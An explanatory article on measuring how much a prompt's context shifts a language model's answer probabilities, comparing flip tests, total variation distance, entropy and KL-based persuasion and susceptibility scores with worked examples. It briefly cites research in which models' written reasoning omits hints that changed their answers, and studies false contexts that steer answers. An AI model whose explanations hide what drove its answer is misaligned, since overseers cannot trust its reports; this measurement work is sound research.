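# Measuring how far a prompt's context shifts a language model's answer distribution

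## What is an answer distribution, and what can a context do to it?

Language models answer questions by continuing text. A prompt usually contains other text before the question, such as instructions, a web page, a document or earlier conversation. This text is called the context, and it affects the answer. To measure its influence, researchers compare a model's answers with and without it. The simplest comparison uses one answer from each case. A finer comparison uses the probabilities of all the possible answers, because a context can change these a lot while the most likely answer stays the same.

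Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers led from ETH Zürich. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) proposed a persuasion score based on KL divergence, a weighted average of log-ratios between two sets of probabilities. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for movement toward an answer that the researcher picks in advance. Both papers start from the model's answer distribution.

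### From the next token to an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and softmax gives every one a probability above zero.

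A language model answers a question by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next token. Once "Charles" has been added to the text, "Darwin" gets a high probability. Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to training data that contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a likely continuation of a question. Wrong answers also get some probability. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a model should assign "Berlin" the highest probability as the next word, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" a lower one still.

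For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities multiply. If "Charles" has probability 0.8, and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 once "Charles" is there, then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.76. Doing this for every answer on a list gives the answer distribution: the probability of each possible answer to the question, with a total of 1. (With real models the multiplication can get expensive, and Du and colleagues make do with the probabilities of the next token alone.)

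The model's output is the whole distribution. Picking one word from it is a separate step, called decoding, which can be done in more than one way. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against describing the process as predicting "the next best word".

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. No chance is involved, so the same model and prompt always produce the same text. It is also the usual way to find the top answer, the answer with the highest probability. This works exactly for one-token answers but can fail for longer ones, because greedy decoding maximises the probability of each next token rather than that of the whole sequence. Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.6 as the first token and is followed by "Darwin" 60% of the time and "Lyell" otherwise, while "Alfred" has probability 0.4 and is always followed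 by "Wallace". Greedy decoding produces "Charles Darwin", which has probability 0.36, even though "Alfred Wallace" has probability 0.40.

Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a segment of length 1, divided into pieces as long as each word's probability. A word with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the segment, so the dart misses it more often than it hits, even if it is the most likely word. According to Jurafsky and Martin, large language models most commonly use some form of sampling, because greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

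Sampling normally has a temperature setting, *T*. The software divides every logit by *T* before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature changes how often the less likely words are sampled, but never changes the words' order of probability.

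### With and without the context

Here *q* is the question, *c* is the context and *cq* is the two joined. Nguyen and colleagues call a model's answer distribution for *q* alone the prior distribution, and its answer distribution for *cq* the context-conditional distribution. The network's parameters are the same in both runs because training fixed them earlier. A prompt changes only the input and the activations that the network computes from it.

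"Prior" here means before the context is added, but the prior still depends on the rest of the prompt, including how the question is phrased. Du and colleagues point out that "The capital of Slovenia is" has a broader set of plausible continuations than the same question in an explicit question-and-answer format. Many systems also put a system prompt, a standing block of instructions, before the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. A fair comparison keeps the phrasing and the system prompt the same in both runs and adds or removes only the context under study.

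Real prior distributions can be very lopsided. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ask a model which of four dictionary definitions suits the word "run": moving fast on foot, directing a business, scoring in baseball, or making a short trip. Without a context sentence, the model puts 93% of its probability on moving fast on foot. They then add sentences that settle the meaning, such as one about a batter who scored a run in the fifth inning.

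A smaller example, which is easier to compute with, uses the question "What is the official language of Austria?" The question and the false claim that the answer is Tagalog both come from Nguyen and colleagues, but the probabilities below are invented. Only three answers are possible, each one token long, and the model initially gives German a high probability. Context A asserts that Austria's official language is Tagalog. Context B only hints at Hungarian, by mentioning the country's long union with Hungary and the Hungarian spoken in its offices. Context C confirms that the constitution names German.

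| | German | Hungarian | Tagalog | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (no context) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Context A (asserts Tagalog) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Context B (hints at Hungarian) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Context C (confirms German) | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

German is the top answer in every row, so greedy decoding prints "German" four times. But sampling at temperature 1 would produce Tagalog in about 2 of 100 draws without a context and about 40 of 100 with context A.

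Temperature changes how large this effect looks. At a temperature of 0.5, the distribution under context A becomes roughly (0.65, 0.01, 0.34), and at 0.1 it is about (0.96, 0.00, 0.04). Someone who sampled at 0.1 would see Tagalog about once in 25 answers and might reasonably conclude that context A hardly matters. The table uses temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### How much probability moved

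The last column of the table holds the total variation distance between each context-conditional distribution and the prior. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, take the difference for each answer, drop the signs, add up and halve:

TV = ½ × Σ | *p*(answer with context) − *p*(answer without context) |

For context A, the differences are −0.35 for German, −0.03 for Hungarian and +0.38 for Tagalog. Their absolute values add up to 0.76, and half of that is 0.38. We halve the sum because it counts moved probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Both distributions add up to 1, so the gains always equal the losses. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Shantanam, 2010) illustrates this with two overlapping curves. We can therefore just add up the gains. Context B moves 0.35 from German to Hungarian and leaves Tagalog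 unchanged. Context C moves 0.09 to German, 0.072 of it from Hungarian and 0.018 from Tagalog.

The scale runs from 0, when the context changes nothing, to 1, when the two distributions have no answer in common. The probability of any yes-or-no fact about the answer can't change by more than this number. Under context A, the probability that the answer is Tagalog rises by 0.38, which is the maximum, and the probability that the answer is something other than German rises by 0.35.

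The total variation distance also describes pairs of draws, one from the prior and one from the context-conditional distribution. *Introduction to Markov Chain Mixing* shows that it is the smallest achievable probability that the two answers differ, when the draws can share their randomness in any way. With context A, the answers therefore differ at least 38% of the time. In the dart picture, the best arrangement corresponds to cutting two segments into pieces and lining the pieces up so that they overlap as much as possible. For context A, the overlap is 0.55 for German, 0.05 for Hungarian and 0.02 for Tagalog, a total of 0.62.

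Total variation distance is easy to compute and explain, but it has no sign and does not show which answer gained probability. Contexts A and B have similar scores, 0.38 and 0.35, though one raises the probability of Tagalog and the other raises that of Hungarian.

### Four effects of a context

A context may move probability to a particular answer, as contexts A and B both do. This is closest to what people usually mean by persuasion.

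A context may instead spread probability across answers. For example, if the context states that reference books disagree about Austria's official language but names no language, German might fall to 0.60 while Hungarian rises to 0.22 and Tagalog to 0.18. This shift of 0.30 is nearly as large as B's, but the context promotes no particular answer and mostly makes the model less certain.

Context C has the opposite effect, concentration, because it raises the probability of the answer the model already favoured. Du and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for looking only at contexts that contradict a model's prior knowledge, and leaving out those that reinforce it or do neither clearly. Such contexts are not unusual. For example, a search tool that works well will often return a page that agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway.

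Entropy is the standard measure of spread. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and with three answers it reaches its maximum of about 1.10 nats when they are equally likely (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The prior in the Austrian example has an entropy of 0.38 nats, and context C lowers it to 0.06. Contexts A and B raise it to 0.85 and 0.77, so they spread probability across the answers as well as moving it away from German. This happens because the prior strongly favors German. Moving probability away from German first makes the answers more even, and only a much larger shift would concentrate it again, on Tagalog. Pezeshkpour, whose 2023 work Du and colleagues discuss, compared entropy before and after stating a fact in the context. This comparison shows how certainty changes, but it can miss a complete reversal. If a context swapped the probabilities of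 German and Tagalog, 0.88 of the probability would move and the entropy would stay the same.

Such a swap would also be an answer flip, a change of the top answer. None of the contexts in the table causes one. Moving probability directly from German to another answer narrows the gap between them by twice the amount moved. Hungarian starts 0.82 behind German, so a flip to Hungarian takes a shift of more than 0.41. Tagalog starts 0.88 behind, so a flip to Tagalog takes more than 0.44. Context A shifted the distribution by 0.38, and a slightly larger shift in the same direction would have changed the printed answer from German to Tagalog.

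A flip therefore results from the other effects rather than from a separate mechanism. It happens when they shift the distribution past a threshold that depends on the prior. If a model started at 0.50 for German and 0.45 for Hungarian, moving just over 0.025 of probability from German to Hungarian would cause a flip.

### How much influence is desirable

None of these numbers is good or bad in itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe a prompt in which a supposed census shows that Tagalog is the most commonly spoken language in Austria, and they note that the right response is unclear. One might want the model to keep answering German, as its training data suggest, or to accept the new information, since facts change after training ends.

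The task usually determines how far a model should follow its context. A summary of a news article should be faithful to the article, including the parts that are wrong. Critiquing the article's objectivity may require outside knowledge, and checking its accuracy certainly does. Suppose the article contains the claim in context A, and a model puts probability 0.40 on Tagalog. The model has followed its context far too little if the question is which official language the article gives for Austria, but far too much if the question is which official language Austria really has. The distribution is the same in both cases, so any distance computed from it is too.

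How far a context shifts the answer also depends on what the model learned in training. Du and colleagues contrast a prompt in which Harry Potter hugs Lord Voldemort with one in which Susie hugs Alia, each followed by a question about how friendly the pair are. Training data contain a great deal about the enmity between Harry and Voldemort, so one would expect the hug to shift that answer less. The hug is the only information the model has about Susie and Alia, so a large shift in that answer is appropriate.

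## Why do tests of the top answer miss part of a context's influence?

The simplest way to test a context's influence is to ask a model the question with and without the context and check whether its answer changes. In the Austrian example, this test would record no influence, even for context A, which raises the probability of Tagalog from 0.02 to 0.40. Such tests are common. Nguyen and colleagues name eight studies from 2021 to 2023 that checked whether a context changed the greedily decoded answer.

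### How flip tests work

One of the eight is *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre and colleagues (2021). They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, replaced the answer in the passage with a different name, and recorded which of the two names the model gave. From these counts they computed a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

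If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substituted answer to 60 and something else to 10, the ratio is 30/90, or 0.33, because the ten other answers are excluded. A ratio of 1 means that the model never gave the substituted answer. A hundred questions on which the passage had the same effect as context A would give a ratio of 1, even though each passage had raised the probability of the substituted answer by 0.38.

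Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, use a similar count to compare techniques that make a model rely more, or less, on its context. Their benchmark has three types of context. Gold contexts support the correct answer, conflicting contexts contradict what the model remembers, and irrelevant contexts have no bearing on the question. The binary context utilisation score works as follows:

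- For a gold or conflicting context, the score is 1 if the model's top token is the one that the context promotes, and 0 otherwise.
- For an irrelevant context, the score is 1 if the top token is the same as it was without the context, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark then averages the scores for each type of context. In the Austrian example, context A gets 0 because the top answer is still German, and context C gets 1 because it promotes German, the top answer. Yet context A moved about four times as much probability as context C. Context C would also get 1 if it had no effect on the model, since German was already the top answer without it. With gold contexts, the score measures whether the answer agrees with the context, which partly depends on what the model would have answered without the context.

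Some researchers select cases to study by whether the model's top answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. They look only at cases where the model switches to the hinted option, so they exclude cases where a hint raises an option from 5% to 45% without making it the top answer.

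### How large a shift a flip needs

When probability moves straight from the leading answer to a rival, the gap between them narrows by twice the amount moved. But a context can also lower the leader and raise the rival by different amounts. In general, then, a flip happens only if

leader's loss + rival's gain > gap between them

This also sets a minimum for the total variation distance. Neither the leader's loss nor the rival's gain can be larger than that distance, because it equals the total gain, and the total loss, of all the answers. The left-hand side is therefore at most twice the total variation distance (TV), and every flip requires

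TV > ½ × gap

| | Gap before | Leader's loss + rival's gain | Probability moved | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A (rival: Tagalog) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.38 | no |
| Context B (rival: Hungarian) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.35 | no |
| Near tie | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | yes |

The near tie is a question with only two possible answers, whose probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). This 2-point shift flips the top answer, while context A's 38-point shift does not. A flip test therefore misses a large effect and reports a tiny one as complete. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair of cases. A flip test counts added text as relevant if it raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but as irrelevant if it raises the probability from 1% to 49%.

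A context can move more than half the gap without causing a flip. If it takes probability from German and splits it equally between Hungarian and Tagalog, each gains only half of what German loses. Hungarian then overtakes German only after about 0.55 has moved, compared with 0.41 if all of it goes to Hungarian. In the extreme case, with an unequal split, a context could move 0.56 of the probability, taking German from 0.90 to 0.34 and leaving the other two answers at 0.33 each. The three answers would be almost equally likely, but there would be no flip. With more possible answers, even larger shifts can leave the top answer unchanged. With a hundred, the leader could fall from 0.90 to just above 0.01 and remain the top answer.

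Flip tests can also lead people to credit the wrong text. After context A, German leads Tagalog by only 0.15. If a second sentence moves another 0.08 from German to Tagalog, Tagalog becomes the top answer by 0.48 to 0.47. Someone who adds the two texts one at a time and looks only for flips would credit the second sentence with the whole change, although context A moved nearly five times as much probability.

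Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because a flip rate depends on the gaps in the prior distributions as well as on the contexts. A model with very lopsided priors will flip less often than a model with many near ties, even if contexts move the same amount of probability in both. Hagström and colleagues measured the strength of a model's memory as the probability of its top token without context, and correlated it with the binary score. On CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where a band was formed, the correlation was −0.44 for conflicting contexts and 0.35 for irrelevant ones. Models with a strong memory therefore tended to keep their original answer with both kinds of context.

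The gap condition would produce this pattern even if every context moved the same amount of probability. The pattern would also appear if contexts had less influence on well-remembered facts, and the binary score can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern is also far from universal. For conflicting contexts, the correlation was 0.09 on Natural Questions, a set of questions with passages from Wikipedia, and 0.26 on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset.

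### What the hidden shift does when answers are sampled

If a chatbot answers the question about Austria 1,000 times, sampling at temperature 1, context A raises the number of Tagalog answers from about 20 to about 400. Chance would rarely change the first count by more than about 10 or the second by more than about 30, so the difference would be obvious from counting the answers.

The effect can remain substantial at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, Tagalog still appears in about a third of calls with context A, but only about once in 2,000 calls without it. The absolute increase is a little smaller than at temperature 1, but the relative increase is far greater.

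Users who ask only a few times would also notice the shift. In five calls at temperature 1, the chance of getting Tagalog at least once is about 10% without the context and 92% with it. This matters if one wrong answer is enough to cause harm. But some software asks the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. With context A, it would return German, as greedy decoding does.

In the near tie, by contrast, sampling would make the flip hard to detect in the chatbot's output, even though it looks decisive under greedy decoding. The first answer would appear about 510 times in 1,000 calls without the context and about 490 times with it, and chance alone often produces a difference of 20 between two such runs.

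### Hidden shifts in real models

The Austrian probabilities are invented, but researchers have found the same kind of shift in real models. Nguyen and colleagues took 500 questions about official languages and put a false statement before each one, for example that Brazil's official language is French. They gave these prompts to Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct and sorted its greedy answers by whether they matched the false statement, the model's original answer, or neither. They also scored how far each context had moved the model toward the false answer.

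The scores were generally higher when the greedy answer had switched to the language named in the context, so flips identified many of the more influential contexts. But some contexts had high scores because they made the named language much more likely, even though it did not become the greedy answer.

A context that supports the model's top answer can also cause a large shift without changing that answer. In one of Hagström and colleagues' examples, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters completes the phrase "The White Stripes originated in". It gives Detroit a probability of 0.53 without a context and 0.99 when the prompt first states that the band originated in Detroit. At least 0.46 of the probability has moved, more than in context A.

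In the same example, adding an irrelevant sentence about a comic created in Denmark changes the model's top answer to Michigan, with a probability of 0.98. The binary score is 0, the same as if the model had answered Denmark. Detroit is in Michigan, though, so the new answer is vaguer rather than wrong. The added sentence strongly affected the wording of the answer, but a flip count doesn't measure how much the meaning changed.

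Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied shifts that should not happen. They wrote 155 groups of physics problems, with four versions in each group that differ only in one irrelevant detail. They used a computer algebra program to check that the detail could not affect the correct answer. In one group, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. Each version also gives a different floor area for the laboratory: 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres.

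Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the correct answer, 36 joules, to all four versions, so the flip rate is zero. But the larger floor area in the last version cuts the probability of that answer to about 36% of what it was in the first, a drop of 1.03 in log probability.

Mishra and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of pairs of versions whose answers differ. They use it only as a secondary check because it depends on the decoding settings and on the program that extracts an answer from the model's text, and because it misses changes in confidence that do not change the top answer. Their main measure is the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the first version of the problem. They call a group of versions sensitive if this drop is at least 0.5 nats, a fall in probability by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 140 groups they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct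 was sensitive on 70 and Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32.

We cannot tell from these counts how much probability moved, because a drop in log-probability gives the ratio between the old and new probabilities, not the difference. A drop of 1.03 nats could be a fall from 0.90 to 0.32, which would matter a great deal, or only from 0.09 to 0.03.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the two scales can differ. The correct answer to a torque problem is 6.928 newton-metres, and the irrelevant detail is the torque of a separate machine. Llama answers 8 to every version, so its flip rate is zero. When the other machine's torque is 6.9, the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 2 nats, and the group counts as sensitive. However, that answer's probability was only about five in a quadrillion to start with. The irrelevant number changed the model's calculations, but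 the change in this answer's probability would never be noticeable in its output. That change is rightly negligible in both the flip rate and the total variation distance, unless the probabilities of other answers also changed.

The measure also follows only one answer and counts only falls in its probability. A detail would not make a group count as sensitive if it raised that answer's probability or moved probability between two wrong answers.

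### What happened when researchers replaced flips

Two papers compare flip-based tests with versions that use probabilities. Both papers are about faithfulness, meaning how well a model's explanation reflects what determined its answer. Faithfulness and persuasion are different problems, but both require measuring how much a change in the text affects the answer.

Siegel and colleagues started from the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues (2023), which inserts a word into a question and checks whether the model's top answer changes. If it does, the word must have mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The test's score is the percentage of these changes in which the model's explanation leaves the word out. For example, one problem describes four horses pulling a carriage and asks whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses"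 moved 0.7 of the probability, and the model explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny.

The researchers criticise the test for using flips, and also for a loophole. A model that repeats the entire question as its explanation will always mention the inserted word, and so gets a perfect result. Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, measures the total variation distance for every insertion, whether or not the answer flips. It then computes the correlation between that distance and whether the explanation mentions the word:

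correlation = (mean TV when mentioned − mean TV when not mentioned) / standard deviation of TV × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

Suppose four inserted words shift 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 of the probability, and the explanations mention only the first two. The mean shift is 0.5 for the mentioned words and 0.1 for the others, the standard deviation of all four shifts is 0.21, and the correlation between mention and shift is 0.94. If the explanations mention the first and third words instead, the correlation falls to 0.24. If none of the four words changed the top answer, the original test would have nothing to score in either case.

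Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three sizes of Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, and three sets of questions. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and used another model to filter out the sentences that made least sense. For the largest model, with the explanation written after the answer, the results were:

| Questions | Flips the explanation left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
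| ECQA (common-sense multiple choice) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the new one. Its explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention influential and unimportant words about equally often.

This is good evidence against the original test, but weaker evidence against using flips at all, because the new test changed two things. It replaced flips with total variation distance, and it added a comparison between mentioned and unmentioned words. The ECQA result seems to come mainly from the second change, since the problem there is that the explanations mention almost everything. A correlation based on flips might have revealed that too. Distances still have an advantage, because every insertion contributes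 to the result, even when it causes only a small shift that a flip test would record as zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made a more direct comparison by changing a model's beliefs so that they knew which explanations were faithful. For example, they told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions her work as a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good measure of faithfulness should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. They call the share of pairs in which a measure does this its diagnosticity.

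They tested four measures that damage or alter the model's written reasoning and look at what happens to its answer. The measures cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots, add mistakes or paraphrase it. In the binary version, the score depends on whether the answer changes. In the continuous version, it depends on how much the model's prediction scores change. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks, with the binary score first and the continuous score second:

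| Change to the reasoning | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 0.030 → 0.752 | 0.014 → 0.501 | 0.082 → 0.468 | 0.060 → 0.490 |
| Replaced with dots | 0.008 → 0.824 | 0.004 → 0.554 | 0.047 → 0.432 | 0.050 → 0.515 |
| Mistakes added | 0.074 → 0.493 | 0.082 → 0.580 | 0.150 → 0.579 | 0.085 → 0.440 |
| Paraphrased | 0.278 → 0.561 | 0.025 → 0.561 | 0.186 → 0.609 | 0.050 → 0.510 |

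The continuous version does better in all 16 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Part of that margin probably comes from the researchers' formula, which counts a tie as a failure. A binary measure has only two possible scores, so it will often give both explanations the same one. A score of 0.008 therefore more likely means that the measure almost always produced a tie than that it scored the wrong explanation higher 99% of the time.

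Counting each tie as half a success shows how much ties could matter. Even if every failure of a binary measure was a tie, its score would rise only to halfway between its present value and 1. For the reasoning replaced with dots on the fact-checking task, that is 0.504, still far below the continuous version's 0.824. The continuous version scores higher in 7 of the 16 comparisons, however many ties there were. In the other nine, the result depends on the number of ties, and the binary version could score higher in all four multi-step comparisons.

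The continuous scores are also low. Guessing would give 0.5, and only three of the 16 scores are above 0.6. A measure that uses probabilities can register small differences between two explanations, but those differences may have nothing to do with faithfulness. The corrupted text may be part of the problem. Zaman and Srivastava point out that reasoning cut off in mid-sentence can be unusual input for a model, and that alone may change its predictions.

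### When a flip is the right thing to count

Flip tests are useful when a program uses greedy decoding and acts on the answer it gets. Context A makes no difference to what such a program does, and a flip count correctly records this. In the near tie, the context changes what the program does, however little probability moved. Counting flips is therefore a good way to measure how often a misleading web page would change the program's output.

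Flip tests also need no access to probabilities, so anyone with access to a chatbot can run one. A full answer distribution is harder to get. Mishra and colleagues define a measure that compares whole distributions but do not use it, because for open-ended answers it would require either a restricted list of answers or repeated sampling. Both take more work and add error.

The results are also easy to understand without any knowledge of probability distributions. On the conflicting CounterFact statements, Hagström and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the context 26% of the time, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 3% of the time, and Cohere's Command A every time. But we can't tell from the 3% figure whether GPT-4.1 mini usually gave the context's answer a probability of 1% or 49%.

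Hagström and colleagues also report that their binary score and a continuous one, which tracks changes in token probabilities, generally show the same trends. The one exception was a group of instruction-tuned Qwen models that were further trained to use relevant contexts, which did unusually badly on the continuous score. The researchers suggest that this training had already raised the probability of the context's answer before the model saw the context, leaving less room for an increase.

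The gap condition helps explain why the two scores usually agree. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's many questions, and each context moves 0.05 of the probability from the top answer to the second most likely one. The top answer will flip wherever the gap is below 0.10, which is 10% of the questions. If the contexts move 0.10 instead, 20% of the questions will flip. The flip rate is then proportional to the average shift, even though we can infer little about the size of a shift from a single flip.

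This fails when the gaps are not spread evenly. If nearly all of them are above 0.80, as they would be for well-known facts, shifts of 0.05 and 0.35 both produce almost no flips. Averaging also doesn't help compare particular contexts on a particular question. Contexts A, B and C all have a flip count of zero, so ranking them requires the probabilities.

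## How does the KL-based persuasion score measure the shift?

The persuasion score of Du and colleagues is a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions in information theory. It compares two distributions by dividing their probabilities, whereas the total variation distance subtracts them. For example, context A raises the probability of Tagalog from 0.02 to 0.40, and the persuasion score uses the 20-fold increase rather than the gain of 0.38.

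### The score term by term

To compute the score, divide each answer's probability with the context by its probability without it, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm is positive if the context made the answer more likely, negative if it made the answer less likely, and 0 if nothing changed. Then multiply each logarithm by the answer's probability with the context, and add up the results:

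persuasion score = Σ *p*(answer with context) × ln [ *p*(answer with context) / *p*(answer without context) ]

For context A, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Without context | With context A | Ratio | Logarithm | Weighted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.492 | −0.2709 |
| Hungarian | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.63 | −0.470 | −0.0235 |
| Tagalog | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.996 | 1.1983 |
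| Total | | | | | 0.9039 |

Context A therefore scores 0.904 nats. The weights come from the context-conditional distribution, so the score is an average over the answers the model gives with the context present. Raising *e* to the power of 0.904 gives about 2.5, so answers sampled with context A are, on geometric average, about 2.5 times as probable as they would have been without it.

Context B scores 0.452 and context C scores 0.071. Contexts A and B have almost equal total variation distances, 0.38 and 0.35, but A's persuasion score is twice B's because Tagalog starts from a much lower probability than Hungarian. Context A raises Tagalog's probability by a factor of 20, and context B raises Hungarian's by a factor of 5.4.

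The score can't be negative, although single terms can be, as German's is here. Because ln *x* is never larger than *x* − 1, if we invert every ratio, the weighted logarithms add up to at most the sum of the old probabilities minus the sum of the new ones, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is the negative of this sum of logarithms, so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if the context changes no probability.

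### Half of a mutual information

Du and colleagues define the persuasion score as the "half-pointwise mutual information" between the context and the answer, rather than as a KL divergence between a model's answer distributions with and without the context.

The pointwise mutual information between a context and an answer is the log of the ratio of the answer's probability given that context to its overall probability across all the contexts the model might receive. Suppose the model receives context A half the time and context B the other half. The overall probabilities are then the averages of the two distributions, 0.55 for German, 0.24 for Hungarian and 0.21 for Tagalog. The pointwise mutual information between context A and Tagalog is ln(0.40/0.21), or 0.64.

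Averaging this quantity over all answers and all contexts gives the mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Du and colleagues instead keep the context fixed and average only over the answers, which gives a number for that particular context. They point out that standard references on information theory do not mention this concept.

If we do complete the average, the result is the susceptibility score:

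susceptibility score = Σ *p*(context) × persuasion score of that context

The persuasion score is defined for one context and one question, while the susceptibility score is defined for a question alone and measures how easily contexts in general change the model's answer. Most questions in the study are about an entity, meaning a named person, place or thing, so Du and colleagues usually refer to an entity's susceptibility. They also average over entities to score contexts such as "Only give wrong answers to questions", which should affect the answer whatever the question is about.

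The susceptibility score is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the separate context-conditional distributions. With contexts A and B, these entropies are 1.00 and 0.81 nats, so the score is 0.19 nats.

Du and colleagues describe this as the reduction in uncertainty when a context precedes the question. This uncertainty belongs to an observer who knows that the model received A or B, and it falls when the observer learns which one. The model itself was less certain with either context than without them.

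The score's bounds follow from the same difference. The score is 0 if every context leads to the same answer distribution, because the observer learns nothing about the answer. Its maximum is the entropy of the averaged distribution, which it reaches if each context leaves only one possible answer. For a yes–no question, this maximum is at most 0.69 nats if the model puts no probability on any other answer. Questions with many possible answers can score far higher, so it makes little sense to compare scores between the two kinds of question directly.

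### The distribution that the context is compared with

The denominator of the ratio could be either the prior distribution or the averaged distribution. The definition as mutual information requires the averaged distribution, but people who describe the persuasion score usually mean the prior. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, call it the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after the context is provided.

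The choice can reverse a ranking. The table shows the scores of the three contexts against the prior and against two averages, in which all the contexts are equally likely:

| | Against the prior | Against the average of A and B | Against the average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.904 | 0.179 | 0.229 |
| Context B | 0.452 | 0.204 | 0.249 |
| Context C | 0.071 | – | 0.315 |

Context C has the lowest score when measured against the prior and the highest when measured against the average of all three contexts. Contexts A and B lower the average probability of German to 0.70, so C, which confirms German, is the furthest from the average. Adding C to the set also changes the scores of A and B, even though the model's answers to A and B stay the same. A persuasion score computed against the average therefore depends on which other contexts are in the set.

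A short derivation connects the two versions. For any context and answer, the log-ratio to the prior splits into two parts:

ln (with context / prior) = ln (with context / average) + ln (average / prior)

Weight each part by the answer's probability with the context, sum over the answers, and average over the contexts. The part that compares the context with the average becomes the mutual information. In the remaining part, the logarithm is the same for every context. Averaging the weights over the contexts therefore turns them into the averaged distribution, and the result is a KL divergence from that distribution to the prior:

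average KL to the prior = mutual information + KL(average ‖ prior)

With A and B equally likely, this gives 0.6781 = 0.1915 + 0.4866.

The mutual information measures how much the contexts differ in their effects, while KL(average ‖ prior) measures the shift they share. Both A and B cut German from 0.90 to 0.55, but this drop adds nothing to the mutual information. In this example, the susceptibility score leaves out more than two thirds of the average shift.

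If 600 contexts all had exactly the same effect as context A, the mutual information would be 0, even though each context would move 0.38 of the probability and the average KL to the prior would be 0.904. Strictly, a susceptibility score of 0 means that the answer distribution is the same whichever of the contexts the model gets, although Du and colleagues interpret it as no influence of context on that distribution.

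The upper bound, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution, holds only when the KL is measured against that average. With the 600 identical contexts, the averaged distribution is the same as A's and has an entropy of 0.85 nats, but the average KL to the prior is 0.90 nats, which exceeds the bound.

That version also limits each context's persuasion score to at most ln *n* in a set of *n* equally likely contexts, which is 0.69 nats for two contexts and 6.4 for 600. Each context makes up 1/*n* of the average, so it can't make any answer more than *n* times as probable as the average does.

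Du and colleagues' text is ambiguous in places about which version they computed. In the first preprint, they introduce susceptibility as a comparison with the model's answers to "just the query". But the formula they give there for the reference distribution is a sum over contexts, and they state that computing a persuasion score requires marginalizing, or averaging, over all contexts.

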